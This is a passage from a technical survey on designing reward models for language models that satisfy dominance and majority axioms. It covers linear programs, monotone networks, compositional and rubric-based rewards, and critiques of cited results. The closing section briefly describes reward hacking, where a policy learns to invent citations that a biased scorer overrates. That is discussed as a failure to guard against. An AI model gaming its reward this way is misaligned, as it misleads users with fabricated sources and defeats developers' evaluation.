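2. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

The result satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. If most voters rank the same response first, it comes first, and the winner stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking. These guarantees assume that each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward, so that at least one linear reward orders all the unanimous pairs correctly. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without such a reward, the method can't even choose a response for first place.

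The method is also slow. Checking whether a response can take a given place requires solving a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Ranking 2,000 responses could require solving about two million of these. Ge and colleagues present the method as theory and don't test it on data.

The method uses only which pairs voters rank unanimously and which option the majority prefers in each pair, so Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample of voters. Majorities are fairly easy to estimate, but unanimity is not. If 5% of the population disagrees with the majority about a pair, five randomly chosen annotators will all agree with the majority 77% of the time. The method would then treat a 95% majority as an absolute constraint.

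Xiao and colleagues make a smaller change. They keep the Bradley-Terry loss but replace the votes on each pair with one label, the majority's choice. If training can adjust each reward freely and there are no tied votes, the minimum of the loss satisfies

number of majority wins for y = sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the rewards have the same order as the Copeland scores. This is why majority labels restore Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency when every annotator gives a complete ranking and the reward is unrestricted. However, when the majority's preferences form a ranking, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between rewards grow, so no finite rewards minimise it. The developer has to stop training early or penalise large rewards.

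The majority label requires several annotators per pair. With five annotators, a budget of 100,000 labels covers 20,000 pairs instead of 100,000. It also discards the size of the majority, so a three-to-two vote counts as much as a unanimous one.

This conflicts with another condition that Xiao and colleagues propose. They argue that if 60% of people prefer one of two answers, a fair language model would give that answer 60% of the time. The ordinary loss produces a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41, which corresponds to 60:40 odds. The majority version makes the gap as large as training allows, so the language model almost never gives the minority's answer.

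### Writing the axioms as constraints

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that a linear reward can satisfy the axioms. They give each response c in the data its own correction, ε_c, which they call slack, so that its reward is θ·x_c + ε_c. They then look for the smallest corrections that make the axioms hold:

minimise the sum of |ε_c| over all responses

subject to θ·(x_a − x_b) + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η for every required pair, a over b

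and −1 ≤ θ_j ≤ 1 for every weight

Here η is a small positive margin. Without a limit on the weights, the program could make the slack look negligible by multiplying θ by a huge number.

The required pairs are those where a majority prefers a to b, except for a few that the method drops when majority preferences form a cycle. To choose which to drop, it sorts the responses by how many others beat them by majority, fewest first, and drops every majority preference that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, then every response that beats a also beats b, as does a itself. So b has more defeats and comes later in the order.

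This program has a solution for any set of voter preferences. The corrected rewards satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and they rank a response first if it beats every other by majority. Computing them requires solving one program, compared with up to two million for leximax Copeland.

But the guarantee covers only responses in the data. The program computes each correction from voters' comparisons of that response with others. A new response has no votes and therefore no correction, and the program provides no way to predict one from the text. For new responses, the developer can use only the θ·x part of the reward, which may violate the axioms even on the original data.

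A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for its own errors. It adds the following term to the quantity to be minimised, where λ sets the size of the penalty:

λ × sum over required pairs of max(0, η − θ·(x_a − x_b))

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear part of this second program on the Machine Deliberation data described earlier, in which groups of five ranked statements. Each trial used 500 questions. The table shows the share of pairs that each method reversed, for the full 768-dimensional embedding and compressed versions of it.

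| Dimensions | Required pairs, Bradley-Terry | Required pairs, linear program | Unanimous pairs, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |

Nasipuri and colleagues summarise the first row as a 16.12% reduction in violations, but that figure is in percentage points. The violation rate fell from 17.51% to 1.39%, so the linear program removed about 92% of the violations.

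That result is little evidence about new responses because the reward was tested on the same pairs it was fitted to. The rewards of four statements have three independent differences, so 500 questions have 1,500. A linear reward with 768 weights has a lot of freedom to fit these differences, including chance variation in how five people voted. With 150 weights, the advantage shrinks from 16 points to about 2, as expected if much of it came from memorising the data, although compression also discards useful information. A test on held-out questions would show how much of the advantage extends to new responses.

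The comparison may also put the Bradley-Terry loss at a disadvantage. Both methods limited every weight to between −1 and 1. The linear program needed gaps of only 0.00001, so this limit hardly affected it, but the Bradley-Terry loss rewards larger gaps, which the limit restricts. The researchers also stopped the Bradley-Terry optimiser after at most 100 iterations.

On unanimous pairs, the linear program did worse than Bradley-Terry in every compressed version, probably because it treats a three-to-two majority and a unanimous vote alike, while Bradley-Terry counts every vote. The program uses only the majority's choice on each pair, and Ge and colleagues proved that no method of choosing a linear reward from this information alone can always respect unanimity. A developer who cares most about dominance could penalise errors on unanimous pairs more heavily.

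The second program also adds up the sizes of the errors instead of counting them, which can defeat its purpose. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with four responses whose single feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. One voter ranks them, from best to worst, −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, the first program produces a weight of about −0.016, which reverses four of the six pairs, although any positive weight would reverse only two.

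They report that the second program with λ = 30 corrects this by giving a weight of about +0.016, but direct calculation shows that it gives the negative weight for every λ. Both the total error (5.1 against 6.9) and the slack (3.03 against 4.95) are smaller at the negative weight than at the positive one. A version that counts reversed pairs would give a positive weight, but it is an integer program, which is much harder to solve for large datasets.

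### Choosing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and a linear reward but change the data. They represent each comparison as the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The direction of this difference determines which voters prefer which response, and its length determines how strongly the comparison affects the loss.

The best linear reward provably respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and all have the same length. The proof requires at least two voters with distinct directions and works for the Bradley-Terry loss and similar losses. The result covers every possible difference between two responses, including those that never appear in the data.

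This holds because uniform data is symmetric, so a voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and the voter's own direction. Suppose two voters have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a candidate reward model has θ = (1, −0.2). Both voters want the change (0.1, 1), but this θ gives it a reward of −0.1. The alternative θ = (1.015, −0.1) has practically the same length but lies closer to both voters' directions, so it has a lower loss for each of them and the original θ can't be optimal. The same argument applies to any θ that reverses a unanimous preference, since rotating it toward the change that everyone wants brings it closer to every voter's direction.

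If the directions are uniform, the lengths can vary without breaking the properties as long as they do so independently of both the direction and the voter. If the lengths vary with direction, the properties can fail, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with a counterexample that has two features and two groups of voters.

Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data. If 51% of voters share one direction and 49% share another, the condition requires the reward to follow the first group completely, and to switch to the second if 2% of voters change sides. Minimizing the loss produces a compromise instead. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the condition is desirable here, and a compromise that shifts gradually seems more sensible than an abrupt switch.

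A developer can easily make the differences equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. This helps in the one-voter example from the section on theorems, where the best direction was within half a degree of (1, 0) and reversed the voter's preference between b and c. After the division, the best direction is about 47 degrees from (1, 0). This is just past 45 degrees, where b and c tie, so the reward now ranks them correctly.

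Uniform directions are much harder to arrange. Developers can give more weight to comparisons in rare directions, but this doesn't help with directions that never occur, and real responses may not differ in every direction that an embedding allows. If the embedding also changes during training, so do the directions. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for over-represented directions and collecting data to fill the gaps. They don't say how many comparisons this would take, and they report no experiments.

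A more targeted approach is to add training pairs in which one response is known to dominate the other. The edited pairs from the previous section, such as the two paracetamol answers, would work if several judges had checked them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* trains on edits of this kind and reports higher accuracy on a public benchmark. Pathmanathan and Huang make the reward model more robust by adding the failures their search finds to its training data.

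Adding such pairs doesn't guarantee that the model will rank other pairs correctly, and adding only a few may not be enough for it to rank even those pairs correctly. In the earlier example with four responses, the best linear reward was −x − y, and everyone preferred c₀ to c₁, which differed by a small distance δ on each feature. For the reward to rank this pair correctly, the pair has to appear about 14 times as often as each of the others if δ is 0.001, and about 140 times as often if δ is 0.0001. A reward model that can also change its embedding can correct the ranking more easily, since it can learn to place the right dose and the wrong dose further apart.

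Developers should reserve some prompts and kinds of error for testing. Otherwise, the reward model may pass the test because it has learned to recognise the editor's style.

### Rewards that can only rise

When all rewards are linear, a reward model respects unanimity over all possible responses if and only if its reward is a weighted sum of the voters' own rewards, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. This follows from Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, and assumes that there is some change all voters would welcome. The reward −x − y fails because it gives each voter a weight of −1. When the voters are principles and the developer has a score for each, the simplest solution is to forbid negative weights.

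Suppose the reward is r = w₁s₁ + … + w_k s_k, where s₁ to s_k are a response's scores for k attributes and every weight is positive. If response A dominates response B on these scores, no term in the sum is lower for A and at least one is higher, so A has the higher reward. This holds for every pair of responses, including ones unlike anything in the training data. A developer can keep the weights positive by training unrestricted numbers u₁ to u_k and setting each weight wᵢ to exp(uᵢ).

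The same idea works for a neural network that takes the scores as input. Each hidden unit adds up its inputs with positive weights and passes the result through an increasing function, such as the logistic. Raising a score then raises every unit it feeds and, layer by layer, the reward, so the network is monotone. It can approximate rewards like xz + y, where detail is worth more when it is reliable, so it can enforce dominance without imposing separability. A developer who wants both dominance and separability can instead add up a separate increasing function of each score.

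Rectified linear hidden units cause two problems that logistic units avoid. They are flat for negative inputs, so a better response may only tie with the one it dominates. With positive weights, they also make the reward a convex function of the scores, so a response halfway between two others can't get a reward above the average of their rewards. Suppose one answer scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and both get a reward of 4. An answer that scores 5 on each then can't get more than 4, although most people would prefer it to either extreme.

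Positive weights can still violate dominance if they depend on the response. Suppose A scores 6 for accuracy and 3 for style, and B scores 5 and 2. If the network gives A weights of 0.1 and 0.9 but gives B weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A's reward is 3.3 and B's is 4.7. ArmoRM, the model with 19 scores, avoids this because it sets the weights from the prompt alone.

A monotone network also enforces whatever direction the developer chooses, including a wrong one. If confidence is one of the scores, the network must reward it in wrong answers as well as right ones. Fein and colleagues found this defect in trained models. The developer could replace confidence with a score for how well the stated confidence fits the evidence, or let the reward either rise or fall with confidence. In the second case, dominance holds only between responses with equal confidence.

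These guarantees reduce accuracy because the reward can no longer respond to anything the scores leave out. A compromise is to add a second network that reads the full text but can change the reward by at most c in either direction. If A's scores put it more than 2c ahead of B (more than 0.2 when c = 0.1), the second network can't reverse the order. This correction serves the same purpose as the slack in the linear programs, but it also applies to new responses because it is a function of the text.

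### Compositional preference models

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) gets the scores by prompting a language model. The method has three steps.

1. Choose features that people can understand. They used 13, including relevance, readability and specificity.
2. Ask a language model to rate the response on each feature from 1 to 10. Each rating takes place in a separate conversation, so no rating can influence another.
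3. Combine the ratings with a logistic regression fitted to human preferences.

A logistic regression on ratings is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the ratings, with only 13 weights to learn. The ratings describe qualities of the whole response, so this additivity guarantees nothing about how the reward changes when a response gains a paragraph or a step.

To test over-optimisation, they used best-of-n sampling with gold and proxy models, as Gao and colleagues had. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was usually smaller for compositional models than for standard ones, and it widened more slowly as n grew. This held whether GPT-3.5 or the much weaker Flan-T5 supplied the ratings.

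However, the gold model was always of the same type as the proxy. A compositional proxy used the same features and the same rater, GPT-3.5, as its gold model and could differ from it only in the 13 weights, while a standard proxy could differ in billions of parameters. If GPT-3.5 overrates confident answers, both the compositional proxy and its gold model overrate them, so the gap between their scores doesn't reveal the error. The experiment shows that it is hard to get the 13 weights badly wrong, but not that the ratings withstand optimisation.

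A second experiment avoids this problem. Another language model, Claude 2, compared the response each reward model picked as the best of 16 with ordinary responses, on prompts from two public datasets. Compositional models' picks tended to win more often than standard models' picks, even when both kinds of model were built on Flan-T5. Claude 2 may still have shared some of the rater's preferences, since it is also a language model. The method also takes a lot of computation, since rating 16 responses on 13 features requires 208 calls to the language model.

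A compositional preference model doesn't automatically satisfy dominance, even over its own ratings, because ordinary logistic regression can produce negative weights. A negative weight is correct for a flaw such as repetitiveness, but for a merit it means that the reward falls as the response improves in that respect.

This can happen even when the rating predicts human preferences well. Suppose ratings for helpfulness and correctness have correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 with human preference and 0.94 with each other. (ArmoRM's two scores had a rank correlation of 0.94.) For standardised ratings, ordinary linear regression gives correctness a weight of

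(0.45 − 0.94 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.94²) = −0.17

and helpfulness a weight of 0.66. Logistic regression can behave in the same way. Correctness gets a negative weight because, among responses that seem equally helpful, a higher correctness rating happens to go with a slightly lower preference. An answer that improves only in correctness then loses reward.

Forbidding negative weights only slightly reduces the share of variance explained in this example, from 25.3% to 25.0%. The best permitted weights are 0 for correctness and 0.50 for helpfulness. A weight of zero still leaves a tie when only correctness improves, so a developer who wants full dominance should set a small positive minimum. If the constraint reduced accuracy a lot, that would be a sign that a feature is scored in the wrong direction or that its rater is unreliable.

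### Rubrics and other ways to combine scores

A fixed list of features suits some prompts poorly, so rubric rewards use a list of criteria written for each prompt. For the paracetamol question, the criteria might be that the answer gives the right daily limit, states the interval between doses and mentions liver disease. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets.

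With positive weights, meeting one more criterion always raises this reward. Every response to the prompt is scored against the same list, so an extra useful paragraph can't lower the score by changing the divisor, as it can when a reward model averages scores over steps. But because the criteria are pass-or-fail, two answers that meet all of them tie even if one is much clearer, which violates dominance if clarity is a relevant respect.

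*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) trained language models in medicine and science using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward, and got better results than with a judge's single overall rating. Giving the judge the whole rubric and letting it choose the final score often worked better than the weighted sum, perhaps partly because a judge can allow for criteria that overlap or interact. But this gives up the guarantee that meeting more of the criteria never lowers a response's score.

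Yu and colleagues handle interactions more predictably by setting the reward to zero if a response fails an essential criterion. Under this rule, meeting more criteria never lowers the reward. But all responses that fail an essential criterion tie at zero, so a policy that always fails one gets no signal when it improves on the others.

Developers also have to choose the weights. *ENCORE* (2025) deals with reward models that have a separate output, or head, for each of several safety rules. It finds that heads whose ratings have high entropy, meaning they are spread widely across the scale, tend to predict human preferences less well, so it gives them less weight. This needs no extra training, and *ENCORE* reports better accuracy on safety tests than with equal weights. All the weights are positive, so the combined reward satisfies dominance over the heads' ratings. But entropy doesn't measure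 how much a rule matters, so a head for a serious but hard-to-judge harm could get little weight.

Even with good weights, a plain sum lets a very high score on one attribute hide a bad failure on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transforms each reward before adding:

u = log σ(r − r₀)

Here r₀ is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, and subtracting it removes the free constant in Bradley-Terry rewards. σ(r − r₀) is the predicted chance that the response beats the reference on one attribute, so adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying these chances. If the outcomes are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the chance that the response beats the reference on every attribute.

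Suppose answer A scores 6 points above the reference for helpfulness and 3 below it for harmlessness, while answer B scores 1 point above it on both.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum after transforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | +6 | −3 | 3 | −3.05 |
| **B** | +1 | +1 | 2 | −0.63 |

A has the higher plain sum, but B has the higher transformed sum. Because the transformation is increasing, dominance over the two scores still holds, and the result is additive in the transformed scores. The transformation also removes most of the incentive to raise a score that is already high. Raising A's helpfulness from 6 to 7 adds only 0.0016, while raising its harmlessness from −3 to −2 adds 0.92. The paper reports that the transformed sum worked better than the plain sum for training language models to be both helpful and harmless. However, differences among very good responses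 become so small that slight errors in another score can outweigh them.

### Errors in the scorers

The main objection to monotone and compositional rewards is that they guarantee dominance only in the scores, while developers care about dominance in the qualities the scores are meant to measure. If a response is more accurate but the accuracy scorer misses this, even a monotone reward will pass on the mistake.

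In the informal audit of ArmoRM, the correctness score contradicted the human ratings in about 35% of the pairs chosen to differ mainly in correctness. If all the other scores are equal, any reward that rises with the correctness score makes the same mistakes. The stronger reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, which had no such structure, chose the wrong solution to a maths problem 15% to 25% of the time. The two tests used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that the structure does harm, but a guarantee over the scores doesn't make up for their inaccuracy.

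Using more scorers can make this worse. Suppose A is one point better than B on one attribute and equal on the rest, all weights are equal, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A reward that uses only the attribute that differs ranks the pair wrongly 8% of the time. Adding 12 more attributes also adds their errors, which raises the rate to 35%. But a short list of attributes is more likely to omit something important, like the confidential client in the law firm's letter. Developers can reduce the random errors by averaging repeated ratings, at a proportional cost, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every rating.

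Biases in the scorers matter more when a policy is optimised against them. Even if the policy can't increase its reward through a negative weight, it can still learn to produce text that a scorer overrates. If the accuracy scorer favours responses with citations, the policy may learn to invent citations, and a positive weight on accuracy then rewards it for doing so. The log-sigmoid transformation limits what the policy can gain by raising a score that is already high, but it doesn't prevent the policy from gaining when a scorer overrates a response that would otherwise fail.

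Separate scorers make it easier for a developer to find out which one is wrong. If a standard reward model prefers the twelve-tablet answer, the cause could be anywhere in the network, but with a compositional model the developer can check the accuracy scores for the two answers and, if they are wrong, give that scorer access to a medical reference. This works only if the test pairs come from people or sources independent of the scorers. If the same language model checks the pairs and supplies the scores, it will tend to miss the same wrong doses both times, and the measured violation rate will be too low.
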